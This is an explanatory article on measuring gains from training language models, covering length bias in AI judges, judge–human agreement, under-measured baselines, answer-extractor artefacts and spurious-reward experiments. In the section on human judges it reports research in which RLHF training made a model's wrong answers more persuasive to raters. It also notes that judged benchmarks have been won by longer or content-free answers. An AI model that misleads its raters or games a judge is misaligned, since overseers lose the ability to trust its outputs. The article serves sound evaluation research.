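The way ties are counted can change the win rate even more. With 30 wins, 45 ties and 25 losses in 100 comparisons, the win rate is 30% if ties count as losses, 52.5% if they count as half a win, and 75% if they count as wins. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) reports a "win-tie rate", which counts ties as wins, on the grounds that a plain win rate is more open to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Two equally good models would both score above 50% on this measure, so a reader needs to know which rule a team used.

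### Holding length equal

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more, even when the extra words don't help. Length is a poor guide to correctness. In tests by Frick and colleagues on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, a baseline that favours the longer answer was right only 46% of the time, and 31% on programming tasks.

A preference for longer replies could explain the broadband company's 62% win rate. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 comparisons the new model's reply was much longer than the starting model's, and the judge preferred it 70% of the time. In the other 400, the replies were of similar length and each model won half. The new model's overall win rate would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, but it would have won only 50% of the comparisons when the replies were of similar length.

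Real differences in length do not fall into two neat groups, so AlpacaEval 2 uses a regression, a method described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In a simplified form,

probability of a win = σ(q + b · d)

where d is the difference in length, b is the judge's preference for length, and q is what remains of the model's advantage. Setting d to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. In the example, with d = 1 for the much longer replies and 0 for the others, the fit gives b = 0.85 and q = 0, so the length-controlled rate is σ(0), or 50%.

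This adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ordering of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, but it did not make the score independent of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length in one trained model's instructions and got length-controlled win rates between 23% and 29%. Researchers have also won a judged benchmark with answers that had no content.

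The regression can also remove too much. If the new replies are longer because they include steps for resetting a router that customers need, part of the length effect is a real improvement. The company can check this by having a technician read some of the comparisons that the longer reply won.

### How well language-model judges match people

A judge can be unreliable on single comparisons and still rank models well. Frick and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with one common set of grading instructions, agreed with the human voter in 67.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. But the ranking of 20 models based on GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking based on human votes. Over thousands of comparisons, errors that favour no particular model mostly cancel out.

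This reassuring result has two limits. The 20 models came from many developers and ranged from small to very large, while checkpoints from one training run may differ only slightly. Errors that consistently favour one side, such as those caused by a preference for length, also do not cancel out. Accuracy on single pairs matters more when a judge supplies training data. In Frick's experiment, how accurately a reward model ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with the quality of the language model trained with it.

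Agreement between language models and human judges depends heavily on the question. Janiak and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B compare answers with a reference answer, and expert annotators judged 1,920 of the same cases.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Safety | 98.4% |
| Offering a helpful alternative when refusing | 84.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 77.6% |
| Conciseness | 63.2% |

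These are raw percentages, which can be high even for a poor judge. If 95% of the answers in a sample deserve the same verdict, a judge that always gives that verdict scores 95%. The differences still show that a single figure for a judge's reliability can hide a weak area. When Janiak and colleagues scored factual accuracy separately, DPO and another preference method held up best on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers suggest that the win rates in earlier comparisons may partly have reflected style or brevity.

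Language models agree less with people on some practical tasks. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same instructions as the original human raters and measured Kendall's correlation between the models' scores and the human feedback. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs.

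With Qwen-3-32B as the judge, the correlation was 0.33 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies and 0.29 for simplified sentences. It was 0.03 for suggested code edits, where the human feedback was whether a programmer had accepted the edit. This may be partly because the programmers knew what they were trying to build, while the judge saw only the code. Most of the feedback in these tasks reflects individual opinions, so even a very good judge could not reach a correlation of 1.

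Ryan and colleagues did better by generating narrow criteria, adding existing metrics, and using fewer than 100 human ratings to set their weights. For product descriptions, this raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.38 with Qwen as the judge. On only 72 travel plans, the correlation was 0.37 with Qwen as the judge but −0.03 with GPT-4o-mini, so a team would need to check the result against ratings it had not used to set the weights.

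### Mistakes that judges share

A team could reduce errors by adding more judges if the judges made independent mistakes. Gehrmann tested indirectly whether they do, using 7,793 summaries of news articles that people had marked as supported or not supported by the article. The language models matched the human label on 70 to 74% of the summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89%, which is more than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

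If each of these two models matched the human verdict 72% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 60% of the summaries. They agreed on 89%, which means that both differed from the human verdict on about 22% of the summaries and each differed alone on only about 6%. A second judge of this kind would therefore catch few of the first one's mistakes, even though the two models come from different companies. Gehrmann concludes that they rely on similar features of the text.

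Some of these shared mistakes may actually be errors by the human raters, who agreed with one another 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, each rater was right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match a single rater's verdict only about 84% of the time. But a better judge was possible, since a smaller model trained specifically on this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, compared with at most 0.50 for the language models.

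Judges can also favour text that resembles their own, which is called self-preference. Earlier work had found it in language-model judges, and Malik and colleagues looked for it in reward models. They collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked them with reward models built from Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Every reward model ranked the same answers, so answer quality could not explain differences between the rankings. The reward models built from each family ranked that family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data.

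Janiak and colleagues tried to limit this bias by choosing a judge about ten times the size of the models it graded, and they repeated the judging with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Using several judges guards against a bias particular to one of them but would not reveal a mistake that all three share.

### People as judges

Most of these tests treat human choices as the standard, but people can only reward what they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human approval raised approval more than correctness and made raters worse at spotting the model's errors.

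Suppose half of the support model's replies are correct, both before and after training. At first, the company's agents approve 80% of the correct replies and 30% of the wrong ones, for an overall rate of 55%. Training then makes the wrong replies more persuasive, and the agents approve 50% of them. Overall approval rises to 65%, although the replies are no more accurate. The company would see the problem only if it measured approval of wrong replies separately, which requires some replies that it has checked for correctness in another way.

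More raters would not help in this case, because they would all read the same persuasive text. Experts with access to the facts might help. Gehrmann notes that existing metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only very good human judgements can improve them further. He adds that experts willing to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

Visitors to preference arenas such as Chatbot Arena judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so they do not have to guess what the writer wanted, as hired labelers do. However, they do not necessarily know the right answer, and nobody chooses them to represent the users of a particular product. In Frick's experiment, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 50 points higher than the 8-billion version, which means that visitors would prefer it in only about 57% of comparisons.

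A developer can also gain from luck by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. In Frick's experiment, the scores had a margin of error of about 10 points either way after some 2,000 comparisons per model. With that margin, the highest score among nine equally good versions would be about 7 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would remove this advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader concern, which Gehrmann quotes, that if everyone relies on a single leaderboard, developers may tune their models to whatever scores well on it without making real progress.

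### A separate judge for grading

Gehrmann argues, partly on practical grounds, that reward models and evaluation metrics should be treated as the same kind of object. Both can come to depend on features such as length or a confident tone, yet citations between the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the total. To show what the fields miss as a result, he ran a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters on a recent reward-model benchmark. On difficult English-to-Chinese pairs, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On Chinese-to-English pairs, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

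He nevertheless argues that neither can replace the other, because of Goodhart's law. A judge used to train a model should therefore not be the only one to grade it. The same applies to a judge used to choose the training examples, as the evaluator was in the Baseten experiments, or to choose among checkpoints.

The grading judge needs information that the training judge lacked, such as the broadband company's actual refund policy or the customer's account. Without it, a different judge can still make the same mistakes. If the company fits a second reward model to the same agents' comparisons, that model will probably overrate the invented refund rule just as the first did. A language model from another company might do so too, since it has no access to the rules either.

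The company can test such a judge the way Ryan and colleagues test their metrics. They damage some answers and check that the scores fall, then rephrase others without changing their quality and check that the scores stay about the same. The company could insert a false refund rule into 100 good replies and reword another 100. A judge that misses the false rule or marks down the reworded replies is not ready to decide whether the support model has improved.

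## Re-scoring published gains: when the starting model was under-measured

Even with a reliable judge or checker, a gain can be false if the test understates the starting model's ability. Suppose a model can solve 64% of a set of mathematics problems but scores only 49% because the prompt doesn't suit it. Training that teaches it no mathematics but makes it less sensitive to the prompt will appear to add 15 points. Researchers have looked for such errors by comparing the scores that papers report for their starting models with scores from other sources, and by re-scoring stored answers.

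Baselines are under-measured in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than conventional numerical methods. In 60 of them, the conventional methods looked worse than they were.

### Baselines in seven papers on reinforcement learning

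*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a May 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, covers seven widely shared papers. Several of these reported that models improved at reasoning with little or no information about the right answers. The essay compares each paper's baseline with the score reported in the official release of the Qwen models or in a separate study that tested many models under standard conditions. Most of the papers' baselines were much lower. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the figure other sources reported for its starting model. The essay only compares published numbers, although Stoltz and colleagues describe it as an attempted replication.

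In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both correct and deliberately useless rewards. They measured the starting model at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the standardised study measured it at 64.3%. Graphcore Research's short review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes this gap of about 15 points and adds that part of the gain remains after accounting for it. The table shows how much would remain if the trained models' scores stayed the same. The published gains are those that Chandak and colleagues quote; a later revision of the paper changed some of them slightly.

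| Reward during training | Published gain, from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 |

The gain from correct rewards falls by about half, and the gain from random rewards falls by more than two thirds. But correct rewards beat random ones by 7.4 points in both columns, so an under-measured baseline is a bigger problem for claims about how much a method adds than for claims that one method beats another.

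The last column is a rough estimate because it combines a starting score from one set-up with trained scores from another. If the better set-up also added 5 points to the trained models, the gain from correct rewards would be 18.9 points. Measuring the gain accurately requires testing the starting and trained models in the same set-up, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual outputs behind their scores.

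The essay attributes the low baselines to ordinary choices in testing. A prompt may require an unfamiliar answer format, or the scoring program may fail to find the answer in the model's output. A low limit on output length cuts off long solutions. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, may differ from the developer's recommendation. Some tests also leave out worked examples that would have shown the model what to do.

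Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay, matches suspected causes to individual papers. In a paper that trained a model to be more confident, the starting model had not followed the answer format for GSM8K. With a more usual format, the starting model scored higher than the trained model. In another paper, the trained model did not exceed the starting model's official score with worked examples. For three others, the suspected cause is a temperature of 0 or 0.1. These are inferences from the settings the papers describe, and nobody tested them by changing one setting at a time.

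*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports the largest gain in the summary, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It also reports a 27.4-point gain for the same model from a loss term that only encourages varied output, with no reward for correct answers. A low starting score would help explain how training with no information about the answers could add so much.

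*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the Spurious Rewards team that accompanied the full paper, addresses the disagreement over baselines. The team says its results hold across several prompts and attributes differences between papers to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's sensitivity to its prompt. Adding one sentence telling the untrained model to use Python raised its score by 15.0 points. Meaningless filler text raised it by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt and beat every established prompt the team tried, including the one from the standardised study. These results suggest that 64.3% isn't the model's true score either.

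Baselines for the same model can differ widely even within one research group. Slides by He (2025) report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.4% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 77.2% after it. The same group's SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports 63.6% for the starting model. The gain to 77.2% is 24.8 points from the lower baseline and 13.6 from the higher one.

### Marking the same answers twice

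Comparing published scores can't show how much of a gain comes from any one cause. To isolate the effect of the answer extractor, Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated each model's answers once and scored them with different extractors. Any change in the gain therefore had to come from the extractor.

In one question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Anna runs 100 metres in 20 seconds and the model must choose her average speed. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained with reinforcement learning wrote the letter B inside a box, using a LaTeX typesetting command. Both answers were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked only the trained model's answer correct.

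Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, this extractor showed a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu then marked the same outputs with a fixed extractor, meaning one that applies the same rules to both models and accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in plain text. It showed a gain of 9.8 points, from 78.4% to 88.2%. Lyu uses these quantities:

reported gain = trained score − starting score, both from the public extractor = 30.6

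format gain = reported gain − gain from the fixed extractor = 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8

format share = format gain / reported gain = 20.8 / 30.6 = 68%

The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one of the SimpleRL projects had applied reinforcement learning directly to a public model, without SFT. Lyu tested them on ARC-Challenge, the knowledge test MMLU and a harder version called MMLU-Pro. These tests cover material outside the models' mathematical training, so researchers often take gains on them as a sign that better reasoning has carried over to other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors from public code and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

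The difference arose because the trained models used boxes more often. Among outputs whose answer the fixed extractor could read, 27% of those from the starting models contained a box, compared with 58% from the trained models. Reinforcement learning can easily cause such a change, because a reward program that checks only the box gives no reward for a correct answer outside it. On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and GSM8K, the starting and trained models both boxed 96 to 97% of their readable answers, and the format gain for extractors that read only the box was close to zero.

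Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have favoured one side. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the replies without being shown which model had written them or which answers were correct, and a third resolved their disagreements. They chose the same letter as the fixed extractor in 98.6% of the replies where it had found one. They also found answers in about a tenth of the replies where it had found none, and these answers were correct more often for the trained models. Using their readings lowered the format share from 82% to 77%. All three readers were Claude models, so they may share some mistakes, and no person has read the replies.

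The format share depends more on which comparisons are included than on how strict the fixed extractor is. The 82% covers only cases with a clearly positive reported gain. A large format gain makes a case more likely to qualify, so this selection may inflate the format share. When Lyu included every case with a non-zero reported gain that the fixed extractor could read adequately, the share fell to 75%.

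### One set of outputs, many possible gains

The gain in the ARC-Challenge example depends almost entirely on which extractor marks the answers.

| Extractor | Where it looks for the answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clear statement in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 |
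| simple-evals | A line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The real gain is probably smaller than even 9.8 points. The fixed extractor failed to find an answer in 56 of the starting model's replies, but in only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. When the language-model readers marked 80 of the questions, both models scored 90%. Nearly all of the 30.6-point gain in this example may therefore be due to format.

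Lyu wrote the two prompts and chose to apply some of the public extractors to multiple-choice tests for which their developers do not use them. These extractors look for a boxed answer first. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training code, for instance, reads boxes only inside special answer tags, but Lyu applied its extractor to whole replies. When the extractor found no box, it returned the entire reply. The scoring rule then took the first character, so a reply that began with "Answer" counted as option A.

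For these reasons, the 82% does not estimate how much of any published gain came from format. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 18.6 points on MMLU. In Lyu's outputs for the same two models, with a prompt that asks for a box, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the fixed one, and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, the basis for the paper's own evaluation. None of these matches the published figure, because the questions, prompt and sampling settings also differed.

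But published results could contain the same error. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models, which reported 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics. Thirteen of these came from extracting an answer from generated text, and three had no stated method. The remaining one compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, which avoids the extractor but doesn't test the answer the model reaches by reasoning.

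The result also did not hold for a larger model. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO, another reinforcement-learning recipe. He had said in advance that a format share below 40% would limit the finding to models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a box, the untrained 32B model used one in 99% of its replies, compared with 42% for the smaller starting models. When the prompt did not ask, the trained 32B model rarely used one. The size, training recipe and developer all changed at once, so we can't tell from this pair which made the difference. The four smaller pairs all come from one family of releases, and Qwen models account for nearly all of their reported gain.

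Using the same answer extractor for both models can also hide the effect of training. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B and 100 questions, the score from Lyu's extractor fell 19 points after reinforcement learning because the trained model had begun to put its answers in places the extractor did not search. Among the replies the extractor could parse, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. Applying the same rules to both models is therefore not enough if those rules extract one model's answers much more reliably than the other's.

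### When a change of format is a real improvement

Some users need the format. If the broadband company's billing system reads the refund amount from a labelled line in the model's reply, it can't use a correct amount in the middle of a paragraph. The strict extractor then gives the more relevant score, because a model that reliably fills in that line is better for the company even if it works out the amount no more accurately than before.

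Lyu's results with the two prompts help to distinguish useful formatting from a scoring artefact. When the prompt asked for a box, the format share was still 79%, so the trained models were following an instruction that the starting models often ignored. When the prompt did not mention a box, the share was 86%. In that case, the box-only extractor penalised the starting model for omitting LaTeX formatting that the prompt had not requested and that would not help someone reading the answer in a chat window, although the default instructions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B do ask for a box.

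A format gain is not evidence of better reasoning, however, and the company may be able to get it more cheaply by putting two worked examples in the prompt or writing an extractor that reads plain sentences. Reinforcement learning is worth paying for only if these fail or if the company also wants more of the amounts to be correct.

### How much help the starting model should get

Even with a good extractor and prompt, a baseline may be unfair. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) question whether the usual tests can measure reasoning in a base model, meaning one with no post-training. Such a model only continues text, and a likely continuation need not be a correct answer. Good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose and then explain the mistake, so after a question and the word "Answer:", a base model might write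 "C" and go on to explain why C is wrong. Chan and colleagues conclude that a base model's outputs can't be taken as attempts to answer correctly.

On this view, a gain over a base model mixes two changes. Training makes the model attempt the question, and it may also make the attempts more successful. Another of Lyu's pilots tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, under a prompt with its own instructions about the box. The fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the starting model's replies and 24% of the trained model's. The answers it did find were correct 55.8% of the time before training and 56.7% after. Nearly all of the trained model's 12.4-point gain therefore came from giving an answer more often, though the two accuracy figures cover somewhat different questions. The format share was only 31%, because Lyu's definition does not count a missing answer as a format problem. So a low format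 share does not show that a model has learned to reason better.

Worked examples in the prompt reduce this problem because they make the model likely to continue with a correct answer in the right format. But according to the RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, nearly everyone had stopped using them for post-trained models by early 2025. Giving both models the now standard prompt without examples favors the trained model. Chandak and colleagues admit that giving examples only to the starting model isn't entirely fair, but they argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should still beat a prompt that takes almost no effort to write.

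How hard a team should look for prompts that raise the starting model's score depends on the claim it wants to make. To find out whether customers will get better answers, the team should compare the two models with the prompts it would actually use. The filler prompt is irrelevant here, because no customer would type a page of filler text before a question. It matters if someone claims that training taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B new mathematics, because training didn't teach the model to solve problems it could already solve with an odd prompt.

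Chan and colleagues would object that a base model's correct answer is a by-product of imitating text and is little evidence about reasoning. That objection is stronger against claims about a model's internal processes than against these comparisons. If the starting model gives the same correct answers with a suitable prompt, the training was not needed to obtain them, however the model produced them.

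### Measuring both models the same way

Suppose the broadband company tests its support model on the 400 questions about fees and contracts. With an extractor that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", the starting model scores 45% and the trained model 76%, a reported gain of 31 points. Before the company credits the agents' replies with this gain, it can check the measurement, which takes a few days.

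The team should first choose a prompt for each model. It can write five, some with worked examples, and try all five on both models with 50 questions that aren't in the test. Choosing prompts on the test questions themselves would inflate the scores. Each model then takes the test with the prompt that suited it best. Both models need the same number of tries, because the best score from many prompts is partly luck. The team should use the sampling settings that each model's developer recommends and an output limit that lets both models finish. In Lyu's runs, an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters hit the limit of 2,048 tokens on 98.7% of the questions, which left almost no finished answers to mark.

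Both models must also get the same number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal testing budgets among the reasons why published gains may be too high. Another is that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. If the starting model abstains on 20 four-option questions and the trained model guesses at random, the trained model will get about five more right with no gain in knowledge. A customer asking about a fee may be better off with the model that abstains than with the one that guesses.

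The company should store every reply with its prompt and settings, so that it can mark the replies again without running the models. Lyu's re-marking needed only a laptop. Lyu recommends that researchers name the extractor behind each score, report how often it finds an answer in the starting model's output, and mark the same outputs with a second extractor that can read both models' answers. If the company's second extractor gives the starting model 75% and the trained model 80%, then 26 of the 31 points (84%) were format gain. Staff should also read a few dozen replies on which the extractors disagree, because the second extractor may also misread some answers.

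As an extra baseline, the company can train a copy of the starting model on format alone. It collects a few hundred of the starting model's replies to unrelated questions, moves each final answer to a line beginning "Answer:", and briefly fine-tunes the copy on the result. It should keep the wrong answers too, since training only on correct replies would also teach the copy to prefer better solutions. The copy learns to give an answer and where to put it, but learns nothing new about fees.

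Lyu cites a study in which Wang and Heckel used a stronger form of this control. Before comparing models, they used reinforcement learning to adapt each one to a test's format and type of task. The difference between fine-tuned models and their starting models then largely disappeared. That adaptation may teach more than format, so it is a harder baseline to beat than the company's brief fine-tune. If the company's format-only version scores 73% with the original extractor, the 19,000 agent replies account for at most 3 of the 31 points, which could be due to chance on 400 questions.

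## Control experiments on what the starting model could already do

Training a copy of the model on format alone is one control experiment. It repeats the training without one ingredient, so any gain that remains can't have come from that ingredient. Researchers use two further controls to find out how much of a gain comes from what the starting model could already do. In one, they keep the reinforcement learning but replace the reward with one that carries no information about which answers are right. In the other, they skip training and let the starting model attempt each question many times.

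### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points using rewards assigned by coin flip, regardless of the model's answer, compared with 29.1 points using rewards for correct answers. Coin-flip rewards are the same on average for correct and wrong answers, so in theory the model should learn nothing from them.

The gain can't have come from most of the rewarded answers happening to be right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which penalises the unrewarded answers. Because the rewards were random, if most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalised ones were too. The probability of a reward also mattered little. When the team rewarded 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random, the model still gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When no answer earned a reward,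 the model did not change.

The team also rewarded any answer with something inside a box, whether or not it was correct. This reward, which encourages the model to follow Qwen's default instructions, added 13.8 points. That was less than the coin-flip reward added, possibly because learning stops once every answer has a box, as it did in the experiment with the word "Certainly".

The results were less striking on newer problems. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

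Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random, wrong or format-only rewards, and the OLMo 2 models gained substantially only from correct ones. Shao's team also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, including the one that trains on a single example. Both consistently helped Qwen models but often did nothing for other models.

If a paper tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 20-point gain on MATH-500 is no evidence for the reward, because random rewards produce as large a gain. Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families and including format-only and random rewards as baselines. The 7.7-point gap between random and correct rewards is better evidence that correctness mattered, although its size applies only to this model, test and set-up.

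### A habit that training made more common

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. Even so, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with most of the rewards, including the uninformative ones, raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

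If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. The rest must have come from other changes. Shao's team mentions that the trained model also repeated itself less.

To test whether the code caused the gains, the team withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then stopped improving the model. Rewarding wrong answers still helped as much on MATH-500 but less on harder tests, and rewarding correct answers still worked. So code explains some of the improvement, but how much depends on the reward. Rewarding correct answers also made code more common at first, but the model later used it less as it got better at solving problems in words, which suggests that it was learning something new.

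The same habit of answering with code can harm another model. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its answers in words. The format reward made this model worse, but when the team excluded answers containing Python, the model improved by 8.9 points. An uninformative reward can therefore help or harm a model, depending on which habits it strengthens.

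### Whether clipping favours existing habits

Rewards assigned by coin flip don't favour code, so some other part of the training must. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much a change in a token's probability can count in GRPO. The limit applies to ρ, the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and a common range is 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, further rewards for the token have no effect, but penalties still do. Below 0.8, further penalties have no effect, but rewards still do. Random rewards and penalties therefore cancel on average inside the range, while outside it only those that push ρ back towards the range have an effect.

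*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its ρ can't exceed 1.2, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and a probability can't be more than 1. This token therefore never gets the extra push down, but it gets the push up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, so the two pushes roughly balance. Training on coin-flip rewards should then make the model's most confident choices even more confident, which raises accuracy if those choices tend to lead to right answers.

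Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this effect is large enough to matter. Shao's team disabled clipping in three ways, and random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement over 650 steps. But these runs varied widely, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings: their runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This difference in size is not decisive, because with random rewards the larger part points in random directions that tend to cancel over many updates, while a small but consistent effect adds up.

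Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. When results vary this much from run to run, a few runs with and without clipping can't show what effect clipping has.

### Test questions in the pre-training data

Wu's team offers contamination as another explanation. Public mathematics benchmarks circulate online with their solutions, so Qwen's pre-training data may include them. To test this, the team gave each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model completed any questions from a newer test, LiveMathBench.

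The test shows that Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model remembers the answers. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer for 53.6% of them, but a model that can restore the question can then try to solve it. Shao's team found that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers would not explain. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code, so its method seemed to depend on familiar wording. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the stronger hypothesis that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

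Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen, by generating random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Because the answers often have many decimals, the team gave partial credit for close ones. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, the reward is

1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

(apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero). For a right answer of 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75.

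The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Reversed rewards caused performance to collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason for the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being unseen. They involve long calculations with little else to work out, the reward was different, and the model was less sure of its answers. In the ten-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, where clipping should have little effect, so the clipping account also predicts the lack of improvement. Wu's team in fact combines the two accounts, suggesting that clipping strengthens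 the model's confident choices, which are often right on MATH-500 because the model has seen the problems.

Some of the gain also came from how Shao's team measured the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Wu's team measured it the same way in its replication. Both teams used a chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message in a conversation begins and ends. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that has not learned to expect this template, and it was much more accurate without it. In the replication, reinforcement learning raised the model's score to roughly what it could already reach without the template.

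### Stronger models and readier models

Chen's team proposes a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. With random rewards and no clipping, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although training broke down about 50 steps later. It made similar gains with clipping, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models improved.

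The team presents the Llama result as evidence against contamination but reports signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama base model and the teacher model, so this comparison can't rule contamination out.

The mathematical argument for the strength explanation also leaves a gap, because it explains why random rewards do less harm to a strong model but not why they improve it. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and 14 are right. If we add up reward minus group average over the right answers, a perfect checker gives a total of 14 × (1 − 14/16) = 1.75. Rewards set by coin flips give a total of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66. For a weaker model with 8 right answers, the perfect checker gives a total of 4, and coin flips give 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The coin-flip total therefore varies less for the stronger model, which fits the smoother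 training curves that Chen's team observed. But it averages zero for both models, which gives no reason for the stronger one to improve. A model with only 2 right answers would have the same standard deviation as one with 14.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pre-training and a later one that had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to synthetic mathematics problems, and the researchers gave these answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

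| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
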